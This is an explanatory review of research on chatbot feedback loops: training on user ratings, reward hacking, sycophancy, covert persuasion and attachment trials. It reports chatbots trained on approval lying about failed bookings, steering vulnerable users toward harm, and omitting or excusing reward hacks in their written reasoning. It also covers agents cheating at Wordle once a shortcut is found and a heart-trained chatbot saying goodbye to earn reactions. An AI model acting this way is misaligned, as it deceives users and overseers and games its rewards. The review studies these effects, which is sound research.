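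These tests do not include notes saying that the user is vulnerable, so they do not trigger the behaviour the chatbot has learned for such users. The researchers guessed that adding these notes would make the scores much worse. The harmful behaviour also appeared in situations not used in training. For example, the model trained to give advice on actions also consistently lied about bookings.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check. When Williams and colleagues had trained models reason in writing before replying, the models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the written reasoning included the statement that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user painfully, yet it concluded that the doctors were wrong. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that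 coding agents similarly left their reward hacks out of their written reasoning or presented them as legitimate. The model could still recognise the same tricks as reward hacks, but it excused them when judging its own work.

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This reduced harm slightly in some settings, but did not help much even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. In therapy conversations, it made the problem harder to detect. The chatbot still encouraged vulnerable users' harmful habits, but its score on the quiz benchmark fell from 0.14 to 0.06 and its toxicity score from 12% to 4%, both better than before any of the training.

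They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a low cutoff, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes but taught it to discourage people from booking. For instance, after the tool failed, the chatbot agreed with a user who worried that subtitles at a film festival would be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first.

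Filtering failed for two reasons. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed subtle steering, even though it had been told, for bookings, that users could not see errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In therapy talk and politics, it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, yet the trained chatbot still behaved harmfully. The online summary's tentative explanation is that slightly more harmful replies consistently earned higher ratings in the borderline conversations that remained, and the model extended this pattern to much more harmful replies. If so, removing every harmful example from the training data may not be enough, because the remaining ratings can still favour harm.

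### The objection that the users are unrealistic

The researchers wrote the instructions under which the simulated users rewarded harm, so it may seem unsurprising that the chatbot learned to be harmful. They concede that some settings are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and the harmful actions always turn out enjoyable.

Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users give such ratings. Some people like to hear their own views confirmed, and some rate a reply before its bad effects appear. Others cannot see what the system has done, or may want to train it to misbehave. The researchers also cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human annotators' ratings learned to make wrong answers more convincing.

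This reply works better for the booking setting than for the therapy setting. Any user might thank a chatbot for a booking that does not exist, because users cannot see the error. The therapy result requires people who give high ratings to encouragement they may later regret. The experiment assumes that such people exist, without measuring how many there are, and that they can be identified from their conversations.

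Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the Llama model. All of these models are old and weak by late-2026 standards. Newer models might resist such training better or recognise more accurately which users to target. The 2026 studies described below test stronger models on related behaviours but do not repeat this training.

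### Feedback loops without retraining

A model can also learn to exploit feedback while its weights stay fixed. In 2024, Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking. For example, a company might ask a chatbot to write a daily social media post and show it how many replies each earlier post received. If an angry post got the most replies, the chatbot may imitate it in the next one, and after a few weeks the posts may be much angrier.

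*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that a model can adapt to feedback in its context much as reinforcement learning adapts its weights. The feedback need not come from people. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes models that repeatedly revise and grade their own work, and can end up with replies that fit the way they grade but do the task worse.

*COBALT* (2026) studies how models respond to incorrect feedback on their code by giving them faulty test cases, which they cannot edit, and letting them revise their programs. Even the latest models often fitted their code to the faulty tests. A user who insists on a wrong answer puts a chatbot in a similar position, though programming tests lack the social pressure of a conversation.

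*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests whether a model that has cheated once will do so again. Models played the word game Wordle in an environment where they could find the hidden solution. Each run had ten games, and the model remembered the earlier ones. Three models, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played 20 runs. They often needed several games to discover how to cheat, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this setup.

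All runs of a given model started with the same weights, so the lasting difference between runs must have come from what happened during them. This matters for chatbots with long memories because a trick that wins approval in one conversation could carry over to the next through stored notes. But Wordle has no human user, and the experiment does not show how often chatbots discover such tricks with people.

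### Competing for a simulated audience

Companies that train chatbots on users' choices also compete for those users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer to a rival message.

For each real product description, candidate biography or news article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who each chose the message they preferred and explained why. One training method taught the model to imitate the messages that the majority preferred, and another, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's explanations. El and Zou then compared each trained model's messages with those of its untrained version on 1,024 new items per setting, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful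 content.

The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 percentage points means the trained model won 55% of comparisons with the untrained one.

| Setting and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | False or misleading product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | False or misleading product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
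| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm increased in five of these six cases even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch had a silicone case, although the product description mentioned no material. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, while the article reported at least 78. Populist language in election messages also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

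El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can make small changes sound large. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Misleading claims in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, or about three more pitches. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% increase in disinformation from a version of Qwen whose vote share rose by only 2.4 points.

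The harms from competing for approval depended partly on the audience. When El and Zou used the same language model to play the audience but replaced the life stories with basic facts such as age, education and income, the trained models still won more often, and misleading sales claims and populism still increased. However, election disinformation did not change on average, and harmful encouragement in social media posts fell slightly.

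El and Zou also tested the Llama sales model on people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and said the trained model's version would make them more likely to buy in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This is close to the model's 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience, so at least this improvement in persuasion carried over to people. However, the participants made no actual purchases, and El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise false claims. Each model also went through its training data only once, so the experiment does not show what happens when rival companies keep retraining in response to one another.

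### Asking for ratings after the consequences

A customer who believes a chatbot's false claim about a television may rate the chatbot highly and discover the problem only after buying the television. A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, try to correct this by delaying the rating. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates what the user decides and what happens next. Raising false expectations then does not improve the chatbot's rating, as long as the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claimed.

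The researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot could see the features of three options, but the simulated user had to ask about them. True utility was 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the choice failed to meet the user's requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying a suitable television for $500 when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 scored 0.8.

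When the chatbots trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell, dropping below zero in shopping. One of these chatbots told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two televisions had one, although neither did. When the chatbots trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot correctly told the customer that none of the televisions had an 8K screen.

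Liang and colleagues then tested two trained shopping chatbots with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. Buyers later learned whether the product met the requirement and could then return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
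| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared only the immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. The improvement from training on hindsight ratings also extended beyond shopping. On a sycophancy test where lower scores are better, the model trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 for the original model and 0.700 for the model trained on immediate ratings.

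The study used a narrow task, in which the researchers gave people their requirements and the chatbot's answers were written in advance. It is easy to check whether a television has an 8K screen, but the consequences of a quarrel between sisters may take months to emerge and depend on many other things. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations with many stages will need more adaptive simulations. Hindsight also helps mainly when the user has been misled about facts. It would not protect Bob once he has become a conspiracy theorist, because showing him the consequences would not restore his earlier standards.

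### Counting the rest of the conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different fault in single-reply rewards, their tendency to discourage useful questions. Its program scores a reply by simulating several ways the conversation might continue and averaging the results. The score combines task success with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is, minus a penalty for length. A clarifying question can therefore earn credit for a better answer two turns later, as in the restaurant example.

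CollabLLM trained Llama-3.1-8B to edit documents, write code and solve maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. The comparison below is between the version of CollabLLM that kept training on newly simulated conversations and Llama-3.1-8B instructed to ask clarifying questions.

| Measure | Instructed to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text (0 to 100) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
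| Code: programs passing the tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: engagement score (0 to 100) | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% across the three tasks for this version. The absolute gains were small. The gain in engagement was much larger, but a language model scored engagement, and the training also rewarded it.

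Tests with people provide stronger support. In one, 201 online workers wrote documents with CollabLLM, the original model, or a model instructed to ask questions. Those using CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the original model and spent 10.4% less time. They also finished 15.6% faster than those using the model instructed to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Users of CollabLLM praised questions that made them think of new things.

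The training also made the model less likely to answer clear questions directly. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model, but it gave a direct answer to only 72% of clear questions, down from 90%. Some participants in the writing study also said it asked them to repeat information.

Each simulated user in CollabLLM has a fixed goal, so the training cannot reward the assistant for changing what users want. With real users, optimizing for longer-term results improves the system's incentives only if the final score measures something the user would endorse.

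### How simulated users differ from real ones

All these experiments depend on how well a language model imitates a person. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing tasks and found large differences. The simulators missed some common behaviours and produced others that real users did not show. Combining pairs of simulators with different strengths was a first step towards reducing these differences.

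*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers are wordier, more polite and less accusatory than real ones. A simulated customer may give a full name, email address and order number at once, while a real one asks for help with a return "under Sarah". The study concludes that simulators create an "easy mode", which can make assistants seem more capable than they are. Simulators could also make manipulation seem easier than it is, if real people would complain about replies that a polite simulator accepts. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) therefore studies how the choice of simulator affects how well the trained assistant works with people.

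A single simulated training run that results in harmful behaviour is enough to prove that the objective permits that behaviour and that the training method can produce it. A run without harm proves much less, because the training method may have been too weak or the simulated users too hard to exploit.

Simulations cannot show how often the behaviour occurs with real users. Williams and colleagues set the share of vulnerable users at 2%, decided what those users would reward and gave every conversation a rating. To estimate the risk in a real product, a developer would have to measure how many people reward harmful replies, how often they give ratings, and whether a model could identify them from their conversations.

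## Randomised experiments on what repeated conversations do to people

Unlike the simulated users in those training experiments, real users learn from one round to the next. Researchers can measure how they change by randomly assigning people to different chatbots, or to different ways of using one. Such trials can detect changes in the user state θ that the formal models only assume.

Many of the effects below are in standard deviations (SD), which makes outcomes on different scales easier to compare. An effect of 0.2 SD would move an average person from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of the comparison group.

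### Liking a chatbot and wanting to keep it

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people become attached to a chatbot that acts as if it wants to be their friend. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a version of Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 reached the final session.

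The researchers controlled the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they multiplied by a strength λ and added to the model's internal activity as it processed a conversation. At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and took a personal interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Each person's chatbot stayed at one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for the whole month. In tests, a simulated user who asked for a different tone could undo much of the effect of written instructions, which would have been simpler to use, but the same requests barely changed the steered model.

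The table compares the two warm settings (λ above 0) with the two cold ones (λ below 0). All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, slightly faster with warmer chatbots |
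| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, slightly faster with warmer chatbots |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after the month |

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth level of λ = 0.5, and people found the warmest chatbot less appealing. The researchers also scored 100 language models on the same kind of behaviour and estimated that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to λ = 0.28, not far below the peak.

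Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. Kirk and colleagues argue that the two diverged during the month. With each session, people found warm chatbots slightly less engaging and cold ones slightly more engaging. Yet the warm chatbots left people sadder when the week's conversations ended and more interested in seeking AI companionship later. In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on their interest in seeking AI companionship when measured a month later.

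The evidence that wanting increased is weaker than the evidence that liking declined. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have been a reaction to the ending. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate study with a single conversation, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Overall, warm chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot.

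The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they call a sign of dependency. If each measure were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, about 25% of people would fit this pattern, so the figure alone means little. Comparing the groups is more informative. The researchers estimate that one extra person fits the pattern for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional matters.

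Warm chatbots had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the month. People assigned to discuss emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, but ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD.

These results matter for feedback loops because a thumbs-up is closer to a measure of liking, and a return visit is closer to a measure of wanting. Ratings from people's first conversations would overstate how much they will enjoy a friendly chatbot later. Ratings from the fourth week would favour friendliness less, while return visits might still favour it. The results also complicate the assumption, in the model by Wei and colleagues, that users' preferences move towards whatever they see, because people tired of the friendly chatbot, although they did warm to the cold one.

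Giving the chatbot a memory changed little. In the same trial, half the participants had a version that remembered earlier conversations, which made people see it as slightly more of a friend but did not make it more likeable or improve their health. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested memory again with 992 people, who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's had neither. Closeness to the chatbot, its perceived usefulness and people's willingness to take its advice rose in all three groups, and closeness rose no faster with memory or a profile. Repeated use seems to have been enough to produce these increases, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the rise could come from people getting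 used to the study.

Participants in the memory group and the group with neither feature became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those in the group with questionnaire profiles did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a large file of personal data seems more like a machine, and so is harder to use as a substitute for a friend. They did not test this explanation.

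### The amount of use that people choose

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with a kind of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked).

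Participants chose how long to talk, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and more prone to compulsive use, and they socialised less with other people. The analysis allowed for how lonely, dependent and sociable each person was at the start, but it cannot show that longer use caused the change, because someone who had a bad month for other reasons might have turned to the chatbot more.

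The assigned conditions are better evidence of cause, and their effects were small and mixed. At equal amounts of use, people assigned either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than people assigned free conversation. The advantages of voice disappeared among heavy users, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and used the chatbot more compulsively than heavy users of text.

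Even these comparisons are not purely randomised, because the expressive voice led people to talk longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). A ten-minute day was more unusual for someone typing than for someone speaking, so comparing people who talked for equally long undoes some of the random assignment. The clearest causal result may be the increase in time spent talking, which a company that tracks use would probably notice.

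Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole study, but holidays or the season could explain this. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did include a comparison activity. Researchers asked 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. A daily routine can create a habit without any friendly conversation, so a rise in use over several weeks is weak evidence that a chatbot is especially addictive.

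### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people on the effects of chatbot replies that tell users they were right in a conflict. In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic version of this chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did.

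The table shows how far the sycophantic replies moved people's answers, compared with the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

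The effect was smallest in the live chat, where people knew the history of the quarrel and had already formed a view of it. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

People nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. In the live chat, they trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce its influence on their judgement.

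*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which users showed little sign of noticing bad advice or rating it lower. In the experiment, 24 students used two chatbots to help them fix faulty machine-learning programs. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions, and the students did significantly worse with it. They still rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

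Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore combine the harm from flattery with any benefit from being told one is wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports experiments that separated these effects by including a neutral chatbot and using a second model to remove approving language from its replies. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that criticism accounted for part of the difference they found.

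Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 people were assigned a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. People normally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points (0.19 SD) weaker on a 7-point scale among those with the sycophantic chatbot than among those with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted.

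People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent just as much time with other people. They felt better understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, even though it had no memory of earlier sessions. The chatbot may have made ordinary conversations with friends seem less satisfying by comparison.

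Another 500 people then tried all three styles without labels and picked one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic style 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging style were more likely to call its advice objective.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

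Chatbots can be very persuasive when they openly try to change someone's mind. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters across 18,978 conversations and found the AI systems more persuasive. Those conversations were all set up for persuasion, whereas *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it argues only when a relevant subject comes up.

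Researchers built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads and voice, and paid people to use it regularly. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever this would seem natural. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

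| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude towards basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the sentences naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in how much the chatbot seemed to be trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

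The 1-point change is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points). The shift on the broader attitude scale is barely significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test. Weekly surveys showed no sign of a gradual build-up.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to covert argument never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. They made these changes because only a third of the group had encountered the topic in the first five weeks.

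The scarcity of covert arguments explains only part of their small effect. Assignment to covert argument raised the share of people who met at least one by 51 percentage points. Dividing the assignment's effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on those who met one because of the assignment, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings met more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they did not change their minds more. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills may be too weak to change minds, however often the chatbot repeats it.

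Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. In a side experiment, discussing social media with a chatbot that favoured it moved people's views by 0.17 SD at first, and the shift had shrunk to 0.10 SD three weeks later. Among people whose chats had offered an opening to discuss basic income within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who met an argument was 0.14 SD. That estimate is less reliable because people's own behaviour determined who was in this group.

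*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world. The absence of known cases is weak evidence, since successful covert persuasion would be hard to notice. The eight-week trial supports the argument more directly, at least for a chatbot that contradicts people on a single issue. Velez and colleagues caution that they deliberately kept their instructions to the model restrained and did not train it to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive information.

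### Why attachment can change more than opinion

The conversational style and covert argument treatments differed greatly in dose as well as in subject, because a chatbot's manner is present in every reply while its opinion on basic income appears in only a few. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues met the warm or cold style in all of their roughly 20 conversations. People assigned to covert argument had dozens of conversations, of which an average of two or three mentioned basic income.

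People get their political opinions partly from news, friends and their own finances, but they learn what a particular chatbot is like mainly by using it. Beliefs about AI in general fall somewhere in between. After a month with a warm chatbot, people rated AI as about 5 points more likely to be truly conscious, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people with a cold one did. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Repeated conversations can therefore change a belief, at least when every conversation is relevant to it.

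In the persuasion trial, covert argument made people 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using the service, an effect about three times as large as the change in their opinions. They noticed something about how the chatbot treated them, even though its arguments hardly changed their views. The covert argument did not reduce how much they used the service during the trial, when the researchers were paying them to use it.

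The attachment effects are larger but still small. In the three-week trial of sycophancy, advice-seeking and social satisfaction each changed by about 0.2 SD, roughly six times the effect of covert argument but little more than half the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Nearly all the measures of attachment are also self-reported, and a person who says she is sad to lose a chatbot may forget it within a week.

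Velez and colleagues had the chatbot contradict its users. A government or company with an agenda might want this, but training on approval seems to encourage the opposite. To check this, they generated openly persuasive replies to 437 user messages and scored them with a reward model. The covert replies to the same messages scored 0.41 SD higher than the open ones. Users' ratings would therefore tend to discourage open argument, just as they encourage taking the user's side.

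A feedback loop is therefore more likely to strengthen the opinions people already have than to replace them, but the available trials show little strengthening either. In the three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became no more certain of their views, and no less intellectually humble, than people who used the neutral one. This result does not rule out the delusional spirals that Chandra and colleagues modelled, because those would affect few people and might not show up in an average.

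### What a fixed chatbot leaves out

In all of these trials, the researchers kept each version of the chatbot fixed instead of retraining it on participants' reactions, so that they could attribute changes in people to that version. They measured how a chatbot changes its users, and sometimes how users rate it, but not how those ratings would change the next version or how people would respond to that version.

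Combining these results into a feedback loop requires assumptions that no trial has tested. People in the live-chat experiment preferred the chatbot that took their side, and people in the three-week trial became more willing to take their problems to such a chatbot. These results suggest that training on approval would produce more flattery and more reliance. But the people who come to rely on flattery may not be the ones who click thumbs-up, and some may tire of it, as people tired of the friendly chatbot. The second round of the loop could then be weaker than the first.

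Most of these trials could not measure another part of the loop, whether attachment brings people back, because participants had to return to earn their money. Fang and colleagues came closest, since their participants could stop after five minutes or continue.

A trial of the whole loop would have to assign groups of users to separate copies of a chatbot and retrain some copies several times on their own group's reactions, leaving the others without retraining for comparison. Everyone in a group would use the same copy, so the number of groups would matter more than the number of people. Dividing the 3,160 participants in the persuasion trial into 20 groups would give researchers only 20 independent loops to compare.

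## Tests in live products that train on user signals

The researchers in those trials kept each chatbot fixed, but companies train chatbots on users' reactions, and a few have published A/B tests of the results. These tests can include far more people than an academic trial, and nobody pays the users to come back. A company can therefore measure whether a new version makes users return, although companies mostly measure outcomes they hope to increase.

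### An early test at Chai

Chai Research runs an app in which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its users' behaviour to choose replies. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, a reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one. The chatbot's weights stayed the same.

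The reward model learned from records of what users did next. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a different one, and a third whether both would happen. The researchers randomly assigned new users to one of these versions or to the chatbot without a reward model, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the chatbot without one.

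| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer, but the version that lengthened them the most increased return visits the least. A user may send another message because a reply was confusing. Pressing the button for another reply is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction than sending another message.

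The reward model looked only a message or two ahead, yet its effect on retention grew through the month.

Explicit ratings were less useful. About 84% of user ratings were the maximum four stars, so they gave little information about which replies were better. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which was not statistically significant.

*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment on the same app, in which one of three small chatbots, picked at random, wrote each reply. Over a 30-day test, people spent more time with this mixture than with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and more of them returned. The paper concludes that users found the mixture more engaging, entertaining and useful, which reads too much into the results because the experiment measured only time spent and return visits.

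Chai's 2023 system was only part of a feedback loop, because the company had not yet retrained the chatbot on conversations that the reward model had helped produce. Irvine and colleagues proposed this retraining as the next step and called it a "data fly-wheel".

### Training Meta's chatbot to earn hearts

Meta went further and changed the chatbot's weights. Han and colleagues argue that ordinary users are a better source of feedback than paid annotators, because annotators follow researchers' guidelines while users have their own goals and values, and a product should serve its users.

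One reason for choosing heart reactions was that people who gave more of them were more likely to stay. Users who hearted a share of replies 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-up ratings was 5%. These are correlations, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to react and to return.

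Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, which weakens the case for relying on users. The hearts were also concentrated in certain uses, such as bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations and personal writing. A reward model trained on them therefore reflects the preferences of people who react, in the situations where they react, but the company uses it to train a chatbot for everyone. Annotators may be unrepresentative too, but a developer can at least choose which conversations they judge.

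Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
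| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase here means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats messages as independent, but one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

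The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart when they finish a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot learned from it to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving. In one conversation, a user kept typing gibberish, and the version with the highest weight on hearts answered each message with another farewell.

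Han and colleagues found no visible reward hacking in the version with a weight of 0.1. But its responses contained "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline's, and responses from both versions trained on hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions. A milder form of the same pattern would be hard to spot by reading individual conversations.

The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on annotators' judgements, which by the study's own argument may differ from what users want. On the other hand, the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so training a chatbot to score well on it did little to reward accuracy. The live test counted hearts and did not include a question about whether the answers had helped users.

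Safety declined because users seldom reward a refusal, even an appropriate one. The researchers tried with little success to filter such cases out of the heart model's training data, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The chatbot's manner also matters most in these uses, and Kirk and colleagues found in their month-long trial that a warm manner increases attachment.

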